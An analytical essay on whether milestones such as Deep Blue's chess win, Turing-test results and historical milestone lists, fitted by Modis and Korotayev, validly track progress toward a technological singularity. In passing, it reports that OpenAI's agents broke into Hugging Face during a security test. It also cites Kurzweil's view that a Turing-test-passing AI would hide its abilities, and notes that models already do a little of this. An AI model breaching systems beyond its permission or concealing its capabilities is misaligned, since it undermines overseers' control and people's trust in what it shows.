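# Whether milestone events track the progress that would lead to a technological singularity

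## What a marker is and what it is supposed to track

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines that are better than people at improving technology drive progress beyond human pace. Nobody has ever observed one, so forecasters watch things they can see, such as a computer beating a chess champion or an economy growing faster than it used to, and treat these as signs of how near the singularity is. A marker is anything observable that someone uses as such a sign. Some markers are milestones, which either have happened or have not, like the first win against a champion. Others are indicators, which have a continuous scale, like productivity growth. The target is the event the forecaster ultimately cares about, in this case the singularity. A marker is supposed to track underlying progress, meaning the advances that would bring the target about, which nobody can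 observe directly.

One example is a May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. After reviewing the public evidence, he reluctantly concluded in *Automating AI Research* that there was at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved (Clark, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, his case rests mainly on trends in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. These trends are real, but the event they are supposed to predict has no precedent.

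A marker's validity is the degree to which it shows what people take it to show. Doctors can check whether a blood test detects a disease by giving it to many patients and counting how many later fall ill, but nobody can check a marker against past singularities, because there have been none. Nor can anyone calculate a correlation between the two. A correlation coefficient divides by the spread of each variable, and the singularity has had the same value, "not yet", in every year on record, so its spread is zero and the coefficient is undefined. Another year of "not yet" doesn't change this. The case for a marker has to come from an explanation of how it is connected to progress, and from nearer outcomes that do vary, such as whether systems with high test scores also do useful work.

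### Rival targets

Most forecasters start from an argument in the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

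Good's definition implies that the machine, if it exists, designs better machines than people can, but not how much each generation improves on the one before. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion needs gains that stay large or arrive ever faster. Whether they would depends on how hard AI is to improve, which no definition can settle. So evidence that some machine designs chips or algorithms better than people do supports Good's premise much more than his conclusion.

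Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and the old models of the world stop working. Vinge considered AI only one possible route. Computer networks might also "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. A chess program's rating is a poor guide to progress on that last route. Vinge called superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He set aside the mathematician John von Neumann's earlier use of the word because von Neumann seemed to mean only that ordinary progress was accelerating.

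Economists tend to define the target in terms of economic growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) defines the singularity as the time when economic growth crosses 20% a year. The revised version, Nordhaus (2017), refers instead to unbounded growth. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* uses a similar target, "transformative AI", which it defines as AI that drives the growth of world output to about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times its present rate.

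The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" in a different sense. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, he describes people merging with AI by linking their brains to computers, multiplying their mental capacity many millions of times by around 2045. He uses the word as a metaphor and denies that any rate of change becomes infinite.

One of these events could happen without the others. Economic growth might pass 20% a year because robots could do ordinary human work cheaply, even if no mind surpassed human intelligence. That would be a singularity by Nordhaus's definition but not by Vinge's. Either kind could happen without brain implants.

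A marker can therefore be valid for one target and useless for another, as the price of computing shows. Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, treats this trend as the force behind nearly all the breakthroughs he expects, and concludes that the singularity is on schedule. Nordhaus, who examined much the same trend, found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. He argued that this does not necessarily mean faster economic growth, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. Both can be right, since cheaper computing might bring mind-merging closer without changing the economy's growth rate.

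The same looseness affects claims that the singularity has already happened. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the OpenAI chief executive's opinion along with an expert's objection that it is not proved by the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that OpenAI's agents broke into during a security test. The claim is plainly false by Nordhaus's 20% threshold but arguable by Vinge's definition, so no marker could settle it until the speaker says which one they mean.

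### Symptoms and counter-symptoms

In 1993, Vinge predicted what people should see if the singularity was coming and what they should see if it was not. If it was coming, he expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite and finally bringing true technological unemployment. He also expected ideas to spread ever faster, with even the most radical quickly becoming commonplace.

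Vinge's early symptoms that a singularity was not coming concerned hardware. If machine minds proved impossible, or far harder to achieve than most researchers supposed, he expected computer performance curves to begin leveling off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work that further improvement required. In later talks he emphasized software more. In *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, Vinge (2005) advised an audience of programmers not to accept any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, but to work out several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. For the scenario in which progress levels off, these included software that grew more bloated for less payoff, and enormous project failures.

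In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) linked these in a causal chain. Large projects meant to exploit new hardware fail, some so badly that no amount of money can hide the failure. Customers then have less use for faster machines, so manufacturers slow their improvement schedules. Moore's law, the observation that transistors keep shrinking, breaks down even though no physical barrier is near. Materials research then stagnates, partly because it lacks new computers to support it. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stall.

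The chain is more useful than a list because it has an order. If physical limits slowed chip progress while software kept improving, that would not be the failure Vinge had in mind, even though a chart of chip performance alone might look the same in both cases.

The positive symptoms are weaker evidence, because a symptom supports the prediction of a singularity only to the extent that it is more likely if one is coming than if one is not. Vinge noted that programs for algebra and computer-aided design had already taken over much low-level drudgery by 1993, and the internet would have sped up the spread of ideas whether or not superhuman machines were on the way. He also gave no amounts, so it is hard to say how much automation by what date would have counted for or against his prediction.

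Readers can also misuse such a list. Twenty years after Vinge's essay, Edge (2013) published a short piece claiming that "All the symptoms are absent." Its evidence was that computer hardware was not in an uncontrollable runaway and that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. Vinge listed neither as a symptom. The runaway beyond hope of control was his description of the singularity itself, so the piece in effect observed that the singularity had not yet happened. Vinge had said he would be surprised if it had not come by 2030.

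Vinge (2005) raised a harder problem for his own markers in a September 2005 talk. He distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard one, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, like an avalanche. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* recounts that by 2008 he thought a hard takeoff probable, in which a research group gets one experiment right and the world changes within hours. If so, automation and the other markers might show that we are nearing the point where a takeoff is possible, but nothing would mark the takeoff itself. Vinge (2010) answered "maybe" when asked whether anyone knew more about the run-up than in 1993.

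### Why a marker might move with progress

How much to trust a marker depends on how it is connected to underlying progress. There are four possible connections, and each fails in a different way.

The marker may be a cause of progress or a prerequisite for it. Computing power is an example, since Vinge thought human-level machines unlikely before hardware at least matched the brain. A missing prerequisite is strong evidence that the target is not close. Its presence is much weaker evidence that the target is close, because other things may still be missing. It can also be unclear how much of the prerequisite is enough. Vinge reported that at a 1992 workshop, some participants put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude of the brain's power, while others conjectured that the gap might be as wide as ten. Those estimates differ by a factor of ten million, so even perfect measurements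 of existing computers would not have shown how far there was to go.

A marker and progress may also share a cause. Winning at the board game Go does not itself help anyone build the next AI system, but the win may come from cheaper chips and better learning methods that also help with other AI work. In that case, the win is a fair sign of those improvements. If a team instead builds a machine only for Go, it can reach the milestone without any improvement in chips or general learning methods.

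The marker may instead be a consequence of progress. If AI improves, firms give it work that only senior staff used to do, so the automation of higher jobs is a sign of progress that has already happened. Consequences tend to come late, after firms have reorganised and regulators have decided what to do, and they can have other causes, such as a recession that leads an employer to cut senior posts.

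Finally, a marker and the progress it is supposed to track may correlate only by chance. Cinema ticket prices and computing power have both risen for decades, so plotting one against the other would show a close fit, as it would for any two things that rise over time. The risk of being misled this way is greatest for forecasts of the singularity, because they rely on long upward trends and there are no past singularities to test those trends against.

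A marker can have more than one of these relations to progress. When AI systems write the software for AI experiments, their work is a consequence of earlier progress, and it also causes further progress if it speeds up the experiments.

### Moving with progress and moving in proportion

Even when a marker has a sound connection to progress, two separate questions remain. The first is whether it tracks underlying progress, meaning that it rises when progress rises. The second is whether it is proportional, meaning that equal steps on the marker reflect equal steps of progress. Let P be underlying progress and M = f(P) be the marker, ignoring noise. The marker tracks progress if f always rises with P, and it is proportional if f is also a straight line.

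A marker can track progress without showing its pace, as an example from Vinge illustrates. In both his 2005 talks he suggested a "Murphy's Law" to set against Moore's Law, in which the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Suppose hardware power is H and software effectiveness is E = log₁₀ H. Raising H from 1 to 1,000 raises E from 0 to 3, and raising H from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises E from 3 to 6. The second step adds a thousand times as much hardware as the first but produces the same improvement. If this law held, hardware would track software perfectly, but anyone who took exponential hardware growth for exponential progress would greatly overestimate the pace.

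Milestones have a similar problem. Kurzweil expects that by 2029 an AI will pass a demanding Turing test, in which it converses by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He adds that such a program would by then far exceed the best humans in most fields and would have to hide much of its ability, because instant answers to hard mathematics would give it away. If he is right, passing the test would show that AI had closed its last gaps with humans, but not how far ahead it already was in other areas or how much progress remained before the singularity he predicts for 2045.

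A marker that tracks progress is enough to support the claim that AI is further along than last year. To claim that progress has doubled its speed, that the world is halfway to a singularity, or that a singularity will arrive by a date found by extending a curve, one also needs the marker to be proportional to progress, or at least needs to know the shape of f.

Writers on the singularity hold four broad views of what markers can show. Some, like Kurzweil with his lists of events, hold that past milestones trace a curve that can be extended to predict the singularity's date. Sceptics answer that machines can reach individual milestones using methods that carry over to few other tasks, without any general progress. Others accept only signs that research or growth has begun to accelerate itself, especially through the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Nordhaus's growth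 tests belong to this stricter view. A fourth group would first map which developments depend on which, then choose as markers the events whose outcome would most change the forecast.

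## The view that past milestones trace a curve toward the singularity

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known argument that past milestones trace a curve forecasters can extend. In a 1999 book and a 2001 essay, he argued that the rate of change in evolving systems, living or technological, tends to rise exponentially because each advance supplies tools for making the next. Single technologies run into limits, but Kurzweil thinks that whenever one nears its limit, people invent another that gets past it, so the overall trend continues. He expected the 21st century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

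The best argument for dating the singularity from past milestones is the length of the record. A quirk of one field, such as chess programming, can't explain a pattern that runs from the first cells to the internet. Such a pattern would already have continued through several changes of mechanism, from genes to speech to computers, which is some reason to expect it to continue through the next one. If people compiled lists of milestones independently and got the same curve, one person's taste could not explain it.

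Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, made this case with charts. Each point is a milestone, with the horizontal axis showing how long ago it happened and the vertical axis showing how many years passed before the next one. When both axes are logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line, with longer gaps after older milestones.

### Canonical milestones

The dates behind one of these charts came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster who thinks the singularity will never happen. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected 13 lists of turning points, with a total of 302 dates. The lists included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", a museum timeline, a list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer and one of Modis's own. He sorted the dates into time buckets, using longer ones for the more distant past and choosing them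 so that each would contain one cluster of dates. He took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical milestone". The 28 milestones start with the big bang and end with one dated to 1995, which combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome.

Modis wanted to know how much complexity each milestone added. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, each one adds I/ΔT of complexity, where I is the shared importance and ΔT is the time until the next milestone. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap would then add twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap.

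The scores depend almost entirely on the assumption that all milestones are equally important. Modis has no separate measure of complexity, so a milestone scores highly just because somebody listed another event soon after it. He can't yet score the arrival of AI, because its score depends on the date of the next milestone, which hasn't happened.

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) admitted that two of the milestone lists were not independent. He had supplied the dates for Boyer's list himself, and his own list consisted of guesses influenced by the other lists. Another list came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Modis complained that Kurzweil had nevertheless claimed 15 independent sources, counting the average of 13 of the lists as an additional list.

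### From dates to a hyperbola

Kurzweil calls his trend exponential. An exponential curve rises forever but never becomes infinite on a particular date, so it doesn't by itself give a date for the singularity. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a reanalysis first published in 2018, argues that the milestones fit a different curve, one that does become infinite on a particular date.

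Andrey Korotayev, a Russian social scientist, first turned the gaps into rates, a step he took from the Moscow physicist Alexander Panov. Modis's list has the industrial revolution 225 years before 2000 and modern physics 100 years before 2000. The gap is 125 years, so the rate in 1775 is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year. Korotayev followed Kurzweil in leaving out the big bang, which left 27 milestones and 26 gaps. He then fitted a curve of the form

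y = C / (t* − t)^β

where y is the rate, t is the year, and C and β are constants. The remaining term, t*, is the pole: the year in which t* − t reaches zero and the rate becomes infinite. Korotayev chose the pole that gave the smallest squared errors. For Modis's milestones the result was

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

with an R² of 0.9989. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. An exponential function of time managed only 0.28.

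Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola, with a rate of about 2 divided by the number of years left before the pole. On this curve, the rate is about one milestone a millennium in AD 29, 2,000 years before the pole, and about one a century in 1829, 200 years before it. When the rate doubles, it rises four times as fast.

The disagreement with Kurzweil is smaller than it sounds, because an exponential in milestone number is a hyperbola in calendar time. Modis fitted an exponential to the same milestones, plotting them by their number in the sequence instead of by year, and found that each gap was about 47% as long as the one before. Gaps that shrink by a constant fraction add up to a finite total, so infinitely many milestones would occur before a fixed date.

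Korotayev's most striking evidence comes from a second list. Panov, working in Moscow, had compiled 20 "biospheric revolutions" without knowing of Modis's work. The two men used no source in common, and most of Panov's were Russian. Only one event, the origin of life 4 billion years ago, has more or less the same name and date on both lists, and for most of the time between 400 million and 150,000 years ago the two match poorly. Yet Panov's dates gave

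y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

with an R² of 0.9991. Korotayev had doubted both compilers' choices of events and dates, and wrote that he began to take their calculations seriously only when he saw how closely these equations agreed.

Korotayev still doesn't expect an explosion in 2027 or 2029, largely because world population stopped following a similar hyperbola. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted that curve to population from AD 1 to 1958 and got a pole on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Population growth began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s. Korotayev argues that the pole showed roughly when the accelerating trend would have to end, and that the trend ended a few decades early. He interprets the milestone poles the same way, as an inflection after which change slows down, and cites studies that found innovation and economic growth already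 slowing. Those studies appeared by 2020, so they don't cover any effect AI has had on the trend since.

Korotayev is right that the hyperbolic trend must end before the date at which the curve reaches infinity, since nothing can happen infinitely often. But the curve can't show what trend will follow. Population growth slowed because families had fewer children, which is not in itself a reason for machines to stop improving.

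### S-curves and the milestones they predicted

Modis reaches a similar conclusion from his view that all natural growth follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens toward a ceiling. Kurzweil accepts that his trends will eventually flatten, but disagrees with Modis about when, expecting it to happen in the distant future.

Modis tried to estimate how much growth can follow the "knee" of an exponential, Kurzweil's term for the point where growth starts to look explosive. He found that US oil production was at 10% of its ceiling when it reached the knee, and transistor counts at about 3%. World population was at 28% or 8%, depending on whether he dated the population explosion to 1950 or to the 17th century. He concluded that growth beyond the knee is less than a hundredfold, and his 2012 chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* lowered the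 figure to about tenfold. The argument is weak because it rests on only three cases, and because Modis himself had shown that an exponential has no real knee, since the apparent one moves when the chart's vertical scale changes.

His forecasts are more useful because they can be checked against events. In 2002 he projected the next three milestones using an exponential curve and a logistic curve. On the exponential curve, they would arrive after gaps of 13.4, 6.3 and 3 years. On the logistic curve, the gaps would be 38, 45 and 69 years, which put the milestones around 2038, 2083 and 2152. He preferred the logistic curve, which fitted slightly better, though he later wrote that the uncertainties were too large to take the fits seriously.

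In a later update to the article, Modis counted from 1995 instead of 2000. The exponential then predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he reported that none had appeared. The logistic curve predicted one around 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) concluded that this milestone had already come and was AI, which he dates to 2023. The gap after the internet was therefore 28 years, about twice what the exponential predicted and three-quarters of what the logistic curve predicted. Korotayev's hyperbola, taken literally, predicts a gap of about 17 years, which is between the other two predictions. Starting from 1995, it implies milestones as important as the internet in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026.

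This test favours a slowdown, but Modis both forecast the slowdown and counted the milestones. A supporter of exponential growth could propose the smartphone for 2008 and deep learning for 2015 as milestones, and no rule in Modis's method would exclude them.

Another problem with the S-curve is that its peak keeps moving. In the 2002 fit, complexity grew fastest around 1990. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) fitted 14 milestones from the domestication of fire to AI, with an R² of 0.980. This fit put the peak at about the time of AI and the next milestone around 2050. Both times the peak fell close to the end of the data. The milestones show only the rising half of the supposed S, so the falling half depends almost entirely on the choice of formula. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same data could be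 the first half of a logistic curve or the run-up to a singularity.

### Whether the pattern is in history or in the list

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made a more basic objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that a chart like Kurzweil's always points to the time when it is drawn, so one drawn by Benjamin Franklin in 1800 would have pointed to 1800. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past. His answer clarifies the word "singularity" but doesn't explain why the chart points where it does.

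A small example shows how the problem could arise. Suppose a chronicler lists four events, which happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years before she writes. The gaps are 500, 250 and 125 years, so the rates at the first three events are 1/500, 1/250 and 1/125. These equal 2/1,000, 2/500 and 2/250. In each case the rate is 2 divided by the number of years before the day of writing, so the events lie exactly on the hyperbola

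y = 2 / (t* − t)

with its pole, t*, on the day of writing. R² is 1. Yet important events may have happened at a perfectly steady rate throughout those 1,000 years, and the chronicler may just have remembered more of the recent ones. If she had lived 300 years earlier and had the same habit, her pole would have come 300 years earlier too.

Her curve looks a lot like Korotayev's two curves. Hers has an exponent of 1 and a numerator of 2, while his have exponents of 1.003 and 1.01 and numerators of 2.054 and 1.886. The main difference is that his poles come two or three decades after the compilers drew up their lists.

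That difference means very little. Moving the pole from 2000 to 2029 changes the time from a milestone to the pole by no more than about 2% for any milestone over 1,400 years old, and 22 of the 26 rates belong to milestones at least that old. The date therefore depends on the last four gaps. Refitting Modis's dates with the pole in 2000, the year he treated as the present, still gives an R² of about 0.9986, and a pole in 2050 gives about 0.9988. Almost any date in the first half of this century would give a near-perfect fit, so the fit does not make 2029 a precise estimate. Besides, Modis relied mostly on his own list for the 20th century, because the other authors had neglected that period.

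The compilers also seem to have worked somewhat like the chronicler. Modis's buckets lengthen with age and each holds one milestone, which by itself tends to make the gaps between milestones proportional to age, as the hyperbola requires. He defended the buckets by saying that the clusters were visible when he plotted the dates on ordinary scales. But he also had to group events very broadly in the distant past. One milestone, which he dated to 430 million years ago, includes both the Cambrian explosion of animal life and the first reptiles, which Sagan's list places about 240 million years after the flourishing of invertebrates. By contrast, the transistor and the internet, 45 years apart, belong to separate milestones.

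The format of Sagan's list made the recent past look steady instead of accelerating. He compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, so each second represents about 475 years. His last 11 entries are 400 to 500 years apart, and Modis suspected that Sagan was finding something to report for each second.

Defenders' best argument is that Modis and Panov agree even though they shared no sources. This rules out copying, but the agreement could still reflect a shared habit of dividing the recent past more finely. Many of Panov's revolutions mark the start of standard periods, such as the Mesozoic era, the Neogene period and the Middle Ages, and scholars in both Russia and the West use shorter periods for more recent times. The similar numerators are also less surprising than they look, because the numerator depends on how finely a compiler divides the past. It is 2 if each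 event is half as old as the one before, and about 3.4 if the compiler fits twice as many events into the same span. Panov and Modis chose 20 and 27 events for spans of billions of years, so they were bound to get roughly similar values.

The fit also depends on where the list starts. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes cosmic evolution as slowing down for the first few billion years of the universe. Kurzweil's version of the list begins with the Milky Way rather than the big bang. A list with many events from the early universe would start with a long deceleration, which no single hyperbola with a pole in this century could fit.

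The acceleration may still be real. World population grew faster and faster for most of the last two millennia, and that trend doesn't depend on which events people choose to remember. But the milestone lists can't show how much of their acceleration is real, let alone when it will end.

Two tests could help show whether the acceleration is real or comes from the compilers' habits. The first would fit curves to lists compiled in 1700, 1800 and 1900. If the acceleration is real and has a fixed pole (the date at which the curve becomes infinite), all three lists should give roughly the same year, whereas a pole that comes from the compilers' habits should fall later for later lists. The second test would choose milestones by a rule fixed before anyone looked at the dates, such as counting every invention that halved the labour needed to make some staple good, and apply it equally to every century,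 including those with poor records.

Nobody seems to have carried out either test properly. Kelly imagined Franklin's chart but did not assemble the list that Franklin would have used. Korotayev mentions some older calculations, but they give mixed evidence. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams got a singularity in 1921 by one version of his calculation and in 2025 by another. The first date fits the idea that the calculated singularity falls soon after the time of writing, while the second is close to Korotayev's date of 2027. Panov's own method gave 2004 for nearly the same list that Korotayev used, so the choice of method alone can move the date by more than 20 years.

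Modis came closer to the second test in 2025, when he ran a separate analysis of only the events that appeared at least twice in his data. But compilers had already chosen these events, so any bias they share remains. The new lists were not very independent either. ChatGPT produced one, which Modis edited, and the four scientists who contributed single milestones had seen his list first.

Forecasters can make the same mistake when they choose which marker to use. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking exercise from 2026, fitted hyperbolas to five AI metrics: scores on a knowledge test, the amount of AI output a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour. Its author first looked for a single date at which all five curves would go to infinity, but the best fit was always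 the latest date the search allowed, because four of the metrics were closer to straight lines. The author then used only the fifth, the count of papers, and got a Tuesday in 2034. That metric measures what researchers are writing about, which may have little to do with how capable the machines are. A reader later pointed out that three of the test scores were wrong, but correcting them didn't change the predicted date, because it depended only on the count of papers.

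## The view that milestones can be reached without general progress

Sceptics doubt that every milestone marks real progress, especially in AI, as drawing a curve through past milestones assumes. People choose milestones that a person would need broad ability to reach. Someone who plays chess like a grandmaster, for example, can probably also plan, concentrate and learn. But a machine may reach the same milestone by a shortcut that needs none of those abilities, and its success would then show only that the task can be done without them.

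### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued against AI researchers' forecasts for about half a century. "A History of First Step Fallacies" (2012) describes the first-step fallacy as the belief that AI has been inching along a continuum toward true machine intelligence since its first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress toward that goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon.

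Dreyfus took the idea from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation who lost faith in fully automatic, high-quality translation. Bar-Hillel complained in the 1960s that once researchers had made a computer do something new, they assumed the rest was only a matter of technical skill. He thought the step from being unable to do something to doing it a little was much smaller than the step from there to doing it well.

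Bar-Hillel's best-known example from translation was "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. He thought no program could have enough knowledge about the world to translate the sentence correctly, but today's language models do so easily.

The fallacy is a real mistake in reasoning, but a forecast that relies on it can still be correct. The monkey comparison works because everyone knows that trees stop well short of the moon, whereas the limits of early AI methods were unknown, and critics who thought they knew them were sometimes also wrong.

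### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." They allowed that somebody might instead find a trick that was very effective but quite different from human thought, as the wheel is from the leg. A machine that used it would play excellent chess but teach us little about the mind. They saw no such trick in sight.

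In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone at it. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, winning two games, losing one and drawing three. It chose its moves mostly by search. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering about 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, lines of play. The program scores the position at the end of each line on things like material and king safety. It then works backward, assuming that each player always picks their best move.

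A technique called alpha-beta pruning does this with much less computation. As soon as the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it stops examining that move. If it examines the moves in the best order, it needs to check only about 2 × 35³, or 86,000, of the 1.8 billion lines to get the same answer. Deep Blue ran this search on 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess, at up to 200 million positions a second. Engineers and grandmasters supplied the scoring rules and a book of openings.

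Deep Blue used the kind of special-purpose method that Newell, Shaw and Simon had seen no sign of. It could not talk about poetry or even play noughts and crosses. Its method led to better chess programs, and a phone can now run one that beats any person, but it did not lead to a champion at Go, where a player has about 250 moves to choose from and nobody could write good rules for scoring positions.

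Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions. Its successor AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It was more general than Deep Blue, but each trained network still played only one game. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* cites the computer scientist Julian Togelius, who argues that game-playing systems become extremely good at one task and that even small changes to a game can break them.

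The 1997 chess match was a fair sign of faster hardware but a poor sign of the planning and understanding that people had chosen chess to reveal.

### Racter

Deep Blue played excellent chess, but a machine can reach a loosely worded milestone without doing the task well. For example, *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 essay from Second Thoughts, points out that the milestone of the first published book by a computer was reached in 1984, when a program called Racter was credited with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. One passage begins, "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow."

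Racter was a simple special-purpose program, and its 120-page book of stories, aphorisms and imagined conversations would probably never have found a publisher if a person had written it. According to the essay, a fluke or a novelty like this one is enough to meet any milestone of the form "an AI does X for the first time" if X is broad.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, meant it to be very general, since the judge could ask about almost anything.

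For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. In each of the 1,023 games analysed, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then said which one was human. Some systems received a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

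| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, passed the test because interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real people. An earlier study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), used an easier version in which interrogators talked to only one partner at a time. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for actual people.

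The 2025 results also show why passing the Turing test is weak evidence of general progress. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 36% of the time, but the same model reached 73% with a prompt that told it to write very short messages, leave out full stops and not pretend to know much about the world. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

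The interrogators' questions help explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the best reasons for judging a witness to be human was that it didn't know something an AI would know. Kurzweil had expected that a machine would have to hide some of its ability in order to pass a demanding version of the test, and machines already had to do a little of this in these five-minute games.

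Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That seems right. They conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and that intelligence is no longer the main obstacle to passing it. The result most directly implies that a machine can stand in for a stranger in a short online chat, which matters for fraud and for some jobs. It doesn't follow that the machine can do everything else a person can. A test with expert judges and hours of conversation might show more.

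### Bundling several tests

If one test can have a shortcut, an obvious remedy is to require one system to pass several unrelated tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put such a bundle to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. The system has to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that has since ended;
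- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" is;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

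The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report what it is doing in the game. This stops a team from qualifying with four separate programs packaged together.

The time limit on the game rules out another narrow method, very long practice. In 2018 an OpenAI program found all 24 rooms, but it needed the equivalent of thousands of hours of play, far more than a person needs to understand the game.

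Even so, a team could train one network on exactly these four tasks, and it would count as unified but might be useless at a fifth. The limit on SAT papers is meant to stop a program from training heavily on the test, but a strict judge could also use it to disqualify a general model, since a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten papers.

The question was still open in late October 2025, when the forecasters' combined estimate was October 2027. In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick said that only the Atari game remained (Blockchain News, 2026). But he credited several models, while the question requires one system to do everything. In September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence, but for the Turing test it had only results from earlier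 GPT models. So Astra had not yet publicly shown that it could do all the required tasks.

This makes the bundle a strange marker, because it is complete only when its last part is. The date when that happens may now depend less on what models can do than on whether anyone gives a single model all four tests.

### Moving the goalposts

People who take milestones seriously fairly object that sceptics dismiss tests once programs pass them. *Second Thoughts* describes a cycle in which somebody proposes a test that seems to need intelligence, somebody else writes a program that passes it, and everyone sees how the program works and decides that the test never needed intelligence. A sceptic who reaches this conclusion every time can't learn anything from the evidence, because no result could prove them wrong.

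Sceptics are sometimes right to discount a milestone. One way to tell is to ask whether their explanation predicts anything. For example, the explanation that Deep Blue was only searching chess moves predicted that the machine would be useless for other work, and it was useless for other work.

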